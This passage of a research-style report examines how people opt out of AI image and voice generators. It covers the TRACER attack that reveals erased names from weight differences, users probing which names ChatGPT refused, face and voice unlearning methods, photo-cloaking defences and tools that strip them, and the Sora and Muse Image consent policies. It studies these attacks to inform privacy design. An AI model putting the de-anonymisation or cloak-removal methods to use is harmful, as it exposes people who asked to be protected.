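The team also tried the more obvious approach of generating pictures of every candidate with both models and looking for objects that had disappeared. For this comparison, they gave both methods the number of erased objects. The table shows the percentage of erased objects each method found.

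| Erased with | Comparing pictures, one object erased | Comparing pictures, five objects erased | TRACER, one or five objects erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 82.0 | 16.2 | 100 |
| UCE | 92.0 | 36.6 | 100 |
| SPEED | 76.0 | 38.8 | 100 |
| ScaPre | 90.0 | 52.0 | 100 |

Comparing pictures fails on longer lists largely because erasing one object also damages its neighbours, which then look much like erased objects. It is also slow, and TRACER was 150 to 137,000 times faster than the two alternatives the team tried on image models.

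The perfect scores are slightly less certain than they look. Each figure in the table comes from 50 edited models, and 50 successes out of 50 are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6 per cent. The study's results are also slightly inconsistent. For models with five objects erased by SPEED, TRACER got the number of objects right 92 per cent of the time in one test, but in another it recovered the exact set, which requires the right number, 100 per cent of the time. Even a method that succeeds nine times out of ten would expose most people on a short list.

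### What it would take to expose people

None of these tests involved people. Deng and colleagues left faces out because, in their preliminary checks, the methods that suppressed a person also damaged the model's other pictures, so the changes to the weights reflected more than the erasure. That is weak protection for people who opt out, since it depends on the edits causing this damage. Newer methods such as CEASE aim to leave everyone else's likeness intact, which should make the trace of the erasure clearer, though nobody has tested this.

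TRACER also needs a list of candidates that includes the right person. If the list includes Ben and Carla but not Anna, the search could wrongly identify Ben because he fits the change best. A suitable list of celebrities is easy to find, and someone who suspects an acquaintance needs only a short list. Deng and colleagues also describe a way to build unknown names of up to three words, one word at a time, but they report no success rate for it. This method covers only words that the text encoder handles as a single unit, so it would miss many uncommon surnames.

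A joint edit for a million people would probably hide its members better than an edit for twenty, although no experiment has gone beyond twenty. The program stops after choosing 96 words, so it cannot currently list thousands of people. A longer search would eventually be limited by Stable Diffusion's text embeddings, which have only 768 independent directions. Once a linear edit has used all of them, every name lies within the span of the change, so fitting the change no longer distinguishes the people who opted out. Some names might still stand out because the edit responds to them more strongly.

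### Which releases are exposed

The risk depends on what a developer has published.

| What the public can get | What an outsider can compare |
|---|---|
| The original weights and an edited copy | The weights before and after erasure, as TRACER does |
| Several edited versions, but never the original | One edited version with the next |
| The original weights, with the edited model available only as an online service | Pictures from the two models |
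| One edited version and nothing else | What the model draws for different names |
| An online service and nothing else | What the service draws or refuses for different names |

Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model used in most erasure research, belongs in the first row, so publishing an edited copy may reveal who opted out. ETC deliberately damages the text layer, which could make this worse, because anyone with a clean copy of the layer could compare the two and see which names' directions the damage follows.

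A developer can prevent TRACER from comparing a model's weights before and after editing by erasing people before the first release and never publishing the unedited weights. The developer must then keep the unedited copy secret for as long as the opt-out list matters. Even then, an attacker might be able to recover the unedited weights, since Deng and colleagues cite earlier work on reconstructing a model's weights from before it was fine-tuned.

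Updating the model brings the problem back. Suppose a developer releases a model in January with 100,000 people erased, and a new version in February with those people and ten more erased. If nothing else has changed, the difference between the two versions consists mostly of the edits for the ten new people, and TRACER does best on short lists like this. Further training between releases would mix those edits with many other changes, which might hide them, but nobody has measured how well. Larger, less frequent batches should also help, but each person would wait longer.

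A developer could also avoid some exposure by editing only the names of people the model can draw. The change to the weights depends on the name's embedding, so it appears even if the original model could never draw the person. Erasing a private person the model can't draw would leave a trace of her request in the weights without improving her privacy. Removing her photos before training avoids this problem because there is no edit to find.

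### The names ChatGPT would not write

An outsider doesn't need a model's weights to spot a person whom the service visibly treats differently. In late 2024, users of OpenAI's ChatGPT noticed that it broke off whenever a conversation involved the name "David Mayer". According to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, typing the name anywhere in a prompt produced the message "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. Asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left had the same result.

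These refusals concerned text, and few of the people affected appear to have asked for them. But they show how users can work out which names a service refuses. Users tried other names and within days had a list of six. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* gives the other five as Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. One of the site's commenters had noticed the block on Hood about a year and a half earlier, but it had attracted little attention.

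Users could also test theories about why names were blocked. The *New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit against OpenAI cites work by Zittrain and Turley, both law professors, so 404 Media tried the names of other writers cited in the lawsuit. None caused an error. Willison (2024), a programmer and blogger, noted that the refusals affected only the consumer apps, while the interface that OpenAI sells to software developers still produced the names. Users could therefore identify a blocked name by checking that it worked in the developer interface but failed in the consumer apps. Similarly, if a concept differs between two sets of weights, somebody probably erased it.

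OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it removed that block within days. A spokesperson told The New York Times (*Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*) that ChatGPT sometimes withholds information about people to protect their privacy, but that the company does not comment on individual cases. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* found the other five names still blocked after the correction. Because OpenAI had corrected only the one name, this suggested that the other five blocks were deliberate.

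Most of those five had some public history with the company. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely described him as having been arrested for bribery. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written publicly about using European privacy law to have his data deleted. Zittrain said he had never asked for a block, and nobody could explain why Faber was blocked.

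The law professor Turley (2024) describes in *Ghosted by ChatGPT* how the chatbot invented a sexual harassment claim against him and attributed it to a newspaper article that did not exist. He never sued, and he says that OpenAI never contacted him. For more than a year, users who asked about him got an error. He asks whether people should have a right to be known as well as a right to be forgotten, and notes that American law has no established precedent for a right to be known.

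The blocks may have been meant to stop ChatGPT from repeating false stories, but they spread those stories further. To explain why Hood and Turley were on the list, reporters had to describe the invented bribery arrest and harassment claim. The Independent reported that users were already pointing to the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it.

### People who share a name

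The block on "David Mayer" applied to everyone with that name, and nobody outside OpenAI knew which David Mayer had caused it. Some users concluded it was David Mayer de Rothschild, an heir to the banking family, and 404 Media counted five threads about the name on Reddit's conspiracy forum. De Rothschild denied asking for his name to be removed, and ZME Science reported that ChatGPT readily discussed him as "David de Rothschild".

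Another candidate was David Mayer, a theatre historian in Manchester who had died in 2023, aged 94. A Chechen rebel on a terror watch list had once used his name as an alias, and the professor's family told The New York Times that the confusion had thwarted his travel plans, frozen his financial transactions and blocked his academic correspondence. OpenAI would not say whether the ChatGPT block was connected to him. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* reported that one user set their own name in ChatGPT to David Mayer, and the chatbot then refused to acknowledge it.

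A common name hides the person who opted out among the others who share it, but the block affects all of them. If 200 people share a name, one request also blocks the other 199, any of whom may attract the speculation. A rare name leaves almost no doubt about whom the block concerns. The block on "Jonathan Zittrain", for example, pointed to one Harvard professor.

OpenAI now has a more specific procedure, described in *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*. People send proof of identity, links to the chats in question and reasons for removing a particular detail. OpenAI weighs each request against freedom of expression and the public interest, and may decline. Leaving out a phone number or a false claim is much harder to notice than refusing a name, because an answer without one detail looks like any other answer. OpenAI can tell from the proof of identity which David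 Mayer made a request, but ChatGPT still has to work out which one a question is about.

### What a refusal reveals

A picture service faces the same problem if it refuses uploaded photos that match people who have opted out. Suppose one person in a hundred has opted out, and the service refuses 95 per cent of photos of those people and one in a thousand photos of everybody else. Given one photo of each of 100,000 people, it would refuse photos of 950 who had opted out and 99 who had not. A stranger who uploads Anna's photo and gets a refusal can therefore be about 91 per cent sure that she opted out.

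More false refusals would make Anna harder to identify. If the service wrongly refused one in twenty of the others, 4,950 people who never opted out would join the 950, and the stranger's confidence would drop to 16 per cent. But this would protect Anna by turning away thousands of people who wanted to use their own pictures, and the stranger could try again with other photos of her. Hiding the reason for the refusal doesn't help much either, because he can compare the result with those for people he knows have not opted out.

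Limits on how often someone can ask make it harder to copy the whole list. At one request a second, checking ten million names would take 116 days from a single account, but less than three hours from a thousand. Limits do little to protect Anna from someone who wants to know only about her, since he needs just a few requests.

A consent-first rule refuses to depict any real person who has not agreed, so the service responds the same way to photos of people who object and people who have never heard of it. The stranger's estimate of the chance that Anna objects stays at about one in a hundred. He can still discover who has agreed, because the service will depict them.

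## Generators that copy a face or voice from a sample

Erasing a person's name from a model does not stop it from copying a photo that a user uploads. Such copying is the main risk for most private people, since image models cannot draw them from a name. A reference-conditioned generator needs one photo, and a voice-cloning model needs about three seconds of speech.

Arc2Face, a face generator based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, can copy a person's face without being given their name. The user supplies a photo, and a face-recognition network called ArcFace turns it into an embedding of 512 numbers. The program inserts those numbers in place of a word in a fixed sentence about a photo of a person, and the image model draws a face that matches them. The prompt never contains the name "Anna", so editing how the model treats her name has no effect.

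Keeping a person's recordings out of the training data does little to stop a model from copying their voice. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, retrained a voice-cloning model from scratch without the recordings of ten speakers. Its copies of their voices scored 0.687 for similarity to the real ones, against 0.708 for the model trained on those recordings. The retrained model had learned to copy voices in general, including voices absent from its training data.

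### Teaching Arc2Face to draw someone else

Hernandez Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues (2026), in *PIU*, removed people from Arc2Face by retraining it to answer their embeddings with a different face. Write $c_f$ for the person to remove, $c_a$ for the anchor (here another person, not a generic idea) and $\theta^*$ for the original weights. For a noisy picture $z_t$, the retrained model should estimate this noise when it receives $c_f$:

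$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c_a)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c_f)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c_a)\big]$$

The first term is the original model's estimate for the anchor. The bracket is the difference between its estimates for the removed person and the anchor. Subtracting this difference pushes the target past the anchor, further from the person. If one entry of the estimate was 0.5 for Anna and 0.3 for the anchor, then with $\eta=1$ the new target is 0.1. In a test on ten people, copies had a similarity of 0.56 to the removed person without this push and 0.30 with it.

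Training then makes this total small, where $c_r$ is anyone who should stay as they were:

$$\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_f)-\hat\epsilon\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_r)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c_r)\rVert^2$$

The team set $\lambda$ to 10. With neither the push nor the second term, the likeness score for everyone else fell from 0.73 to 0.41, because the model also gave other people the anchor's face.

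To choose an anchor, the team averaged the photo embeddings for each of 9,683 people in a celebrity collection, then picked at random among those whose similarity to the removed person was within 0.01 of 0.2. An anchor that is too similar gives the model almost nothing to change, and one that is too different can distort the picture. In a comparison on 20 people, the output's similarity to the removed person was 0.29 with an anchor at 0.1, 0.39 with one at 0.2, and about 0.45 with more similar anchors. The team preferred 0.2 for its picture quality. Other people's likeness was practically the same with either anchor, so 0.1 would have been better for someone who had opted out.

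Only part of the network needed retraining. In each layer, the team compared how similar the keys and values were for two photos of the same person and for photos of two different people. The gap was widest in a few blocks near the middle of the network, which hold 4.29 per cent of its weights. Retraining all the weights instead cut other people's likeness to 0.29.

The main test covered 50 people, with about 15 photos each. The team removed each person separately from a fresh copy of the model and generated 25 pictures. The table shows the average similarity between the pictures and the person whose embedding the model was given.

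| Method | Removed person | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited Arc2Face | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| UCE, adapted to face embeddings | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| SISS, which subtracts the effect of training photos | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| WID, an earlier method for generators of this kind | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| PIU | 0.31 | 0.72 |

A score of 0.31 is slightly higher than a stranger would typically get. Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues found that, among the real photos, a picture's closest match scored around 0.8 if it showed the same person and around 0.25 if it showed a lookalike, with few scores near 0.4. They also checked whose face each picture matched best and combined the results into a score with a maximum of 100, on which PIU averaged 88.96. If everyone else still matched correctly, that average means that 44 of the 50 people were never the best match for their own pictures, and the other six were at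 least once.

### Lookalikes and borrowed faces

Tok (2026), in *The Nearest Target Is the Wrong One*, tried to reproduce PIU before its code was public and could not get it to work, possibly because of a fault in the reimplementation. Tok instead put a small add-on of 8,192 weights in front of Arc2Face to change the face embedding before the generator receives it. The test used the 30 people, out of 5,956, who most resembled their nearest neighbours, and redirected each person to one of their three nearest.

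When the target was the most similar neighbour, only nine of the 30 people disappeared completely, and 52 per cent of the pictures still matched the removed person. When the target was the least similar of the three neighbours, all 30 disappeared. The choice of target made no difference to other people, whose pictures stayed recognisable about 89 per cent of the time (80 per cent for close neighbours and 98 per cent for randomly chosen people).

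The apparent damage to lookalikes may come from duplicate labels. The most similar neighbours had an average similarity of 0.87 to the removed person, and Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues found that scores above 0.6 almost always belong to one individual. Many of these neighbours are therefore probably the same celebrity filed under two labels. Redirecting a person to a second label for the same person would fail as Tok observed. A recogniser choosing between two labels for one face would also be right about half the time, and it was right 54 per cent of the time for the most similar targets. The results for the other two neighbours are more informative, but the experiment is weak evidence about how removal affects a sister or a cousin.

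Both methods also replace one real person with another. When Tok's test used the least similar neighbour as the target, 710 of 720 pictures matched that neighbour. PIU's anchors are likewise celebrities from the photo collection. Someone who asks for Anna would get a recognisable likeness of a person who never agreed to stand in for her and may have opted out too. A service could avoid this by using an invented face, or a blend of several people, as ETC does for names.

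### Answering a protected voice with a random one

Kim and colleagues used randomness to avoid that problem for voices. They experimented with VoiceBox, a model that speaks a text in the voice from a short recording. Without a recording, VoiceBox speaks the text in a voice that depends on the random noise it starts from.

When a training example contained a protected speaker's recording, a frozen copy of the original model read the text without the recording, and the new model learned to produce the resulting random voice. Such examples made up a fifth of the training data, and the rest were ordinary training on other speakers. A fixed substitute would have been easier to arrange but less safe. If the model always replaced Anna's voice with a higher-pitched version, for example, anyone could lower the pitch to recover the original.

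The team protected ten speakers chosen at random from a collection of about 7,000. The ten had an average of 20 minutes of speech each, of which five minutes were held back for testing. The team also tried a version that needed less computation and used recordings of other speakers as the targets.

| Model | Similarity, protected speakers | Similarity, other speakers | Words wrong, protected speakers (%) |
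|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1 |
| Retrained without the ten speakers | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2 |
| Other speakers' recordings as targets | 0.194 | 0.523 | 2.5 |
| Random voices as targets | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4 |

On the same scale, two real recordings of one speaker scored 0.66 on average and recordings of two different speakers scored 0.09. Twenty-five listeners agreed with the measurements, rating the copies' similarity to the protected speakers at 4.44 before the edit and 1.28 after it on a scale from 1 to 5. They thought the output for protected speakers sounded slightly worse after the edit, and the output for everyone else about the same.

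Two further tests are directly relevant to private people. The method worked on a speaker who was not in the training data, cutting the similarity from 0.678 to 0.186. It also had little effect on copies of people who only sounded like someone protected. For recordings with a similarity above 0.40 to a protected voice, copies scored 0.622, compared with 0.637 from the unedited model.

Retraining the edited model on 15 minutes of speech from each protected speaker restored its ability to copy their voices but ruined its ability to copy anyone else's. Retraining on one minute from each did not restore it. The edit would therefore stop a fraudster who has only a short clip and this model, but not one who uses another cloning tool.

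The edit took 145,000 training steps, compared with 500,000 for the original model. In *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, Lee, Shin and Lee (2026) rebuilt the method on a newer model, F5-TTS, which took 430 hours on two A6000 graphics cards. The method worked far less well on F5-TTS, where similarity fell only from 0.657 to 0.510 for protected speakers and from 0.678 to 0.549 for everyone else.

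### From ten voices to a hundred

Kim and colleagues got nearly identical results with one, three and ten speakers, which might suggest that the method scales. *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning* (Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues, 2026) tested one, 15 and 100 speakers on a model called StyleTTS2. It measured the chance that a copy of an unprotected voice is closer to its sample than a copy of a protected voice is to its own. A score of 0.5 means the edit does not distinguish the two groups, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

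| Approach | 1 speaker | 15 speakers | 100 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training towards the original model's output for another speaker | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Training towards another speaker's real voice | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| The same, with a penalty for resembling a protected voice | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Automatic voice matcher that swaps the sample | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Perfect matcher that swaps the sample | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

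With 100 protected speakers, all the edits to the weights nearly stopped working. The penalty helped most, but it raised the share of wrong words in those speakers' output from 2.8 to 5.3 per cent. Lertpetchpun and colleagues attribute the failure to crowding, because when the penalty pushes a voice away from one protected speaker, it often pushes the voice towards another.

The two matchers in the table do not change the model's weights. They compare the user's recording with those of the protected speakers and, if it matches, substitute somebody else's. A perfect matcher works as well for 100 people as for one, but the real one was useless with 100 because it matched almost everybody. Even randomly substituted voices scored an average of 0.94 against the closest of the 100 protected speakers, above the matcher's cut-off of 0.86. Even with a single protected speaker, its swaps cut unprotected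 speakers' similarity from 0.87 to 0.63. For a long list, a better voice recogniser would probably help more than a better edit to the weights, although a list of millions would make matching harder still.

Lee and colleagues' own method also depends on recognising the voice. The service keeps an embedding for everyone who has opted out and intervenes only when someone submits one of their voices. At certain steps inside the model, it compares the activations $X$ (the numbers passing through a layer) with the average for 30 other speakers, and takes $S$, a direction of length one that points from that average towards the protected voice. It then computes

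$$\bar X=X-\alpha\,(X\cdot S)\,S$$

With $\alpha=1$, this would remove exactly the part of $X$ that lies along $S$. The team used 1.2, which removes slightly more. The method needs no training and only one recording per person. For ten speakers outside the training data, it reduced the similarity from 0.668 to 0.488, which still leaves a good deal of the voice. The method doesn't affect unprotected speakers, but only because the experiment assumed that the service knows whose recording it has, and a service that knows this could simply refuse to copy protected voices.

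### A region around each person

A company can look up a name as a fixed string, but a face or voice varies from sample to sample. A person's next photo may show them older, in sunglasses or half turned away, and each photo has its own embedding. An opt-out must therefore cover a region of embeddings around the person's average. PIU does this by mixing the embeddings of a person's photos in random proportions during training, so that the model also learns to redirect the embeddings that fall between them.

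Choosing the region's size involves the same trade-off as choosing a matcher's cut-off. If the region is large enough to include Anna's cousin, the cousin will get a stranger's face when she uploads her own picture. Nobody can place the region without a sample.

| Method | Sample from each protected person | Most people protected in one model |
|---|---|---|
| PIU | About 15 photos, two-thirds of them for training | 1 |
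| Random voices as targets | About 15 minutes of speech | 10 |
| Training towards another speaker's voice | All but a tenth of the person's recordings | 100, with little effect |
| Lee and colleagues' intervention during use | One recording | 10 |

Lee and colleagues expect most opt-out requests to come from people outside the training data. These people would have to give each company that offers such a generator photos or recordings it did not already have. Even then, a stranger could copy their face or voice with a generator whose developer had never heard of them.

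Checking that uploaders are cloning their own voices avoids collecting samples from people who object. *Alania-2* (2026) describes a Turkish voice-cloning service of the same name, which requires anyone who orders a professional clone to read a text live and compares the reading with the recordings they uploaded. This is one-to-one matching, and the service does not store the voice embeddings. Its instant clones have no such check and rely on the user's statement that the speaker has agreed.

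### Altering photos before posting them

People can also try to protect themselves without asking any company. *No Way To Steal My Face* introduces IDGuardian, which makes small changes to a photo before its owner posts it, so that a generator will copy the face badly. No colour value changes by more than 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

The program finds the changes in 200 small steps. Each step aims to make the embeddings from two recognition networks, FaceNet and CLIP, as unlike the original photo's as possible, and to steer a generator's noise estimates away from those it would make for the unaltered face. The team calculated the changes against a single generator, the SDXL version of IP-Adapter, and then tested them on seven, with photos of 50 people. The table gives the average similarity between the generated pictures and the real person. For the last column, the team saved the altered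 photos as JPEG files at quality 85, a typical setting, before running the generators on them.

| Generator | Unaltered photo | Altered photo | Altered, then saved as JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP-Adapter | 0.382 | 0.036 | 0.141 |
| IP-Adapter, SDXL version | 0.582 | 0.126 | 0.340 |
| BLIP-Diffusion | 0.336 | 0.220 | 0.215 |
| InfiniteID | 0.675 | 0.444 | 0.384 |
| PhotoMaker | 0.327 | 0.142 | 0.135 |
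| DreamBooth | 0.525 | 0.336 | 0.331 |
| InfiniteYou | 0.673 | 0.301 | 0.322 |

The protection carries over unevenly to generators it was not designed for. InfiniteID still produced a fair likeness. JPEG compression removed nearly half of the benefit on the SDXL version of IP-Adapter, and at quality 70 the similarity rose to 0.40. The result with compression is the realistic case because social networks routinely compress uploads. For four commercial services, the team shows sample pictures and describes the defence as partial.

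These tests all assume that the copier has no unaltered photos of the person. The method protects only photos that a person alters before sharing them. It does nothing for photos she posted last year, which a stranger may already have saved, or for a friend's wedding pictures, a school website or a frame from somebody's video. A single unaltered picture defeats the protection on all the others, so the method is most useful to someone with almost no pictures online and of little use to anyone whose pictures have been public for years.

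A platform could close part of the gap by altering every photo on upload, whoever took it. IDGuardian takes 47 seconds per photo on an A6000, so a million photos would take one card about a year and a half. IDProtector, an older method that trains a network to produce the changes, takes 0.42 seconds per photo and would finish in five days, but it protects less, reducing the similarity only to 0.541 with InfiniteYou.

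Someone can also save an altered photo today and copy the face later, once a new generator is unaffected by the changes or a program can remove them. For voices, *Silence-the-Mimic* (2026) describes inaudible noise that people can add to their recordings to disrupt cloning models, but according to *TTS-Guard* (2026), a program called De-AntiFake already largely neutralises this kind of protection.

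Altering photos to stop generators from copying a face could make an opt-out list less effective. The changes work partly by making recognition networks compute the wrong embedding for the face. If Anna has opted out and a stranger uploads one of her altered photos, a matcher based on a similar network may not find her on the list. A generator that resists the changes, as InfiniteID partly does, would still copy her face.

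## Sora and Muse Image: rules for everyone instead of a list

A matcher can protect only people who have supplied a photo or recording. A consent-first rule, which blocks the likeness of anyone who has not agreed, also covers people who have never heard of the service. OpenAI moved from an opt-out to such a rule in 2025. In July 2026 Meta released a feature that relied on an opt-out, then withdrew the feature three days later.

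### OpenAI's opt-out for public figures

OpenAI's DALL·E image models had technical safeguards meant to block every picture of a public figure. OpenAI dropped that approach in March 2025, when it built a new image generator into ChatGPT. According to *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety report on the generator, the model could often draw a public figure from a text prompt alone. OpenAI would let users request pictures of adult public figures, but it still tried to block sexual, violent and hateful pictures, as well as realistic pictures of public figures who were minors. Public figures could opt out of being depicted.

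OpenAI argued that the change would help education, history, satire and political speech. Its head of model behaviour at the time gave another reason in Reservoir Samples' *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*: the company did not want to judge who was "important enough" to protect, so it would let anyone its models could depict decide for themselves. That offer is wider than the one in the addendum, which mentions only public figures. A model might be able to depict someone who has several hundred captioned photos online but isn't a public figure in any ordinary sense. One reader of the post asked about opt-outs for "normal" figures.

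By July 2025, OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) offered public figures an opt-out form. Everyone else relied on a rule that forbade users to edit a picture of any real person without that person's explicit consent. OpenAI checked both requests and finished pictures for forbidden content, but neither check can show whether the person in an uploaded photo has agreed.

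### Consent first on Sora

On 30 September 2025 OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that generates video with sound, together with an app for sharing the results. This time the company required consent by default. According to the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), OpenAI would not generate videos of public figures from text, and would block videos of any other real person unless that person had agreed through a feature called cameo. Users could not upload videos, and OpenAI restricted uploads of photos that showed realistic people.

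A cameo stored a user's appearance and voice. According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), users chose who could put them in videos and could withdraw permission at any time. They could also see and delete every video that included them, even other people's unpublished drafts. Some celebrities joined. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*, describes videos in which police confront the boxer and influencer Jake Paul over a fake hit-and-run. People who joined therefore had to accept that others would invent scenes with them, and could delete the unwelcome ones afterwards.

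The rule failed almost at once for Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*. People with early access to Sora 2 generated his face and voice without his consent. OpenAI's policy already required it, so the problem was enforcement. The system card had reported that OpenAI's checks blocked 98.4 per cent of test videos that put someone's likeness into sexual content, but it gave no figure for how often they stopped a real person from appearing in an ordinary scene.

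Two large talent agencies, Creative Artists Agency (CAA) and United Talent Agency, opted their clients out in early October. Because the service required consent, the clients should not have needed to opt out, although CAA was also worried about its clients' intellectual property. According to MPR News (2025), Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who runs the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, argued that rights holders could not feasibly find every use of their material.

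On 20 October the union, OpenAI, Cranston and the agencies issued a joint statement, published by SAG-AFTRA (2025). OpenAI expressed regret, said it had strengthened its guardrails and promised to respond quickly to complaints. The statement gives "all artists, performers, and individuals" the right to decide whether and how Sora may simulate them, so the commitment that followed one actor's complaint also covers people who have no agent or union. It does not describe the new guardrails or give any measure of how well they worked. The signatories also endorsed the NO FAKES Act, a proposed federal law on digital replicas.

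OpenAI required consent to depict living people but not the dead. Users had made videos of Martin Luther King Jr., including one that showed him stealing from a grocery store, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI puts more guardrails on celebrity likenesses after Cranston leads pushback*. His daughter Bernice King objected, and in mid-October OpenAI paused depictions of him. It maintained that there were free-speech interests in showing historical figures, but said that estates could ask it to block a likeness.

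Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that it was unclear who would count as a historical figure or whether each family would have to apply separately. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Tightens Sora Rules on Dead-Celeb Clips*, OpenAI later agreed to remove "recently deceased" public figures if their relatives or representatives asked. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article in the University of Miami's law review, points out that users could still generate dead celebrities even after the guardrails improved.

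### What OpenAI's rule is now

OpenAI relaxed the consent rule before it closed Sora. In March 2026, *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) announced that users could turn photos of family and friends into videos after attesting that everyone in them had consented. Public figures stayed blocked unless they had set up a likeness of their own. A private person's protection now depended on the uploader telling the truth. OpenAI applied stricter content checks to these videos and watermarked them when users shared them, but this does little for someone who did not want to appear at all.

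The next day OpenAI announced that it would end Sora. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) reported that the company cited growing demand for computing power, and Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) described the app as unprofitable. Neither article attributes the closure to the likeness disputes. The app closed on 26 April. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the end date for the developer interface and said that the company would eventually delete users' Sora data permanently. Everyone who had recorded a cameo and chosen who could use it would have to do both again on the next service.

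OpenAI's current rule on real people's likenesses is in its *Usage policies* (2026), whose latest version took effect on 20 November. Users may not use someone's likeness, including a realistic image or voice, "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity". The rule covers famous and private people alike. It allows an obvious cartoon of a senator without her consent, but not a realistic fake. OpenAI's *Service terms* also require express consent before customers reproduce anyone's voice with Prompt-to-Voice, a tool that makes synthetic voices from written descriptions.

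The policy binds users, but OpenAI's checks catch only some of the people who break it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports a test with prompts written to produce forbidden pictures. One group of prompts covered fabricated or compromising depictions of real people, along with religious figures, attempts to trick the model and other material. In that group, 1.64 per cent of prompts resulted in the user seeing a forbidden picture with one version of the model, and 1.53 per cent with the other. A low rate per prompt does not protect a person from someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1.64 per cent chance, someone who tried 100 times would have an 81 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough guide.

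Neither that card nor OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version mentions the opt-out for public figures. It is unclear whether the 2025 form still has any effect.

### Three days of Muse Image

Meta launched Muse Image, an image generator built into its Meta AI assistant, on 7 July 2026. Users could tag an Instagram account in a prompt, and the model would use that account's pictures as references. According to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026), users could tag any adult's public account.

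Private accounts were excluded. Owners of public accounts who objected had to open Instagram's settings, find "Sharing and reuse" and turn off two switches, one for posts and one for reels, according to MacRumors' *Stop Others Using Your Instagram Photos in AI Prompts*. The switches were on by default, and Engadget's *Here's how to block Meta from using your Instagram pictures* reports finding them on in France too.

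Account owners had no direct way to learn that someone had used their pictures, because Instagram would not notify them about content made with Meta's AI features, according to a support page quoted by Android Authority. FindLaw pointed out that Instagram might, however, notify them when another account reused a post directly. Neither opting out nor making the account private deleted AI pictures that people had already made.

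The switches also applied to accounts, although the people harmed are those whose faces are used. A woman who appears in her friend's public holiday photos could not turn off her friend's setting, and somebody without an Instagram account had no setting. Excluding minors' accounts did not exclude pictures of children on their parents' accounts. One critic quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Meta suddenly retracts new ‘gross’ AI feature* raised this problem and also mentioned strangers whom creators film in public.

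SAG-AFTRA advised its members, and all other Instagram users, to opt out. CAA published a statement against the product. The consumer group Public Citizen called the feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy. Meta withdrew it on 10 July. In an update to *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), the company said it had meant to help people be creative while giving them "control over whether their public content could be referenced", and conceded that the feature had "missed the mark".

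Meta's description of its intent is accurate to the extent that owners of public accounts did have a switch. But they could use it only if they knew about the feature, and Meta was relying on the news to inform them. CMS's *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the underlying technology was not especially new and that the objections concerned the use of people's public posts. Muse Image remains available and works from photos that users supply. Removing the tags took away the easiest way to reach a stranger's pictures, but a user can still save a public photo and upload it, unless Meta's other checks block the request.

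Meta also runs a consent-first feature, described in its *How to create images and videos of yourself or others*. A user takes a photo of herself in the Meta AI app and can add three more photos and a voice recording. She then chooses who may depict her: only herself, followers she approves, followers she follows back, or everyone. Meta notifies her when someone uses her likeness, and she can delete the results, including drafts. People who want to depict a friend can send a request, and Meta invites the friend to install the app if she does not have it.

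As with the withdrawn tagging feature, if a user deletes her likeness, existing public pictures and videos of her stay up until she deletes them one by one. Here she at least has a list of them, which nobody had under the tagging feature.

### One comparison or ten million

A consent-first rule needs less face matching than an opt-out. Suppose Mark uploads a photo. If the service detects a realistic person in it, it compares the face with Mark's own template (one-to-one matching) and with the templates of anyone who has allowed Mark to depict them. If none match, it refuses the photo. If Mark tags a friend instead, the service checks her permission without matching any faces. The number of comparisons depends on how many people have given Mark permission, not on how many use the service.

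To honour an opt-out, the service has to compare Mark's upload with the template of everyone who has refused. If ten million people had refused and users uploaded a million faces a day, that would take ten trillion comparisons a day. With templates of 512 numbers, a graphics card that does ten trillion multiplications a second could finish them in under nine minutes. False matches are harder to manage, because at a rate of one in a million, each face would match about ten people on the list by chance.

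The rules also fail in opposite ways when a matcher does not recognise a face. In the earlier example, the matcher recognised a clear photo of Anna, missed her in sunglasses and mistook her cousin for her. Suppose it also mistakes Anna for her cousin, who has agreed to the use of her own face.

| Uploaded photo | Who uploads it | Opt-out list that includes Anna | Consent-first rule |
|---|---|---|---|
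| Clear photo of Anna | Mark | Refused | Refused |
| Anna in sunglasses | Mark | Allowed | Refused |
| Anna's cousin | The cousin | Refused | Allowed |
| Clear photo of Anna | The cousin | Refused | Allowed |

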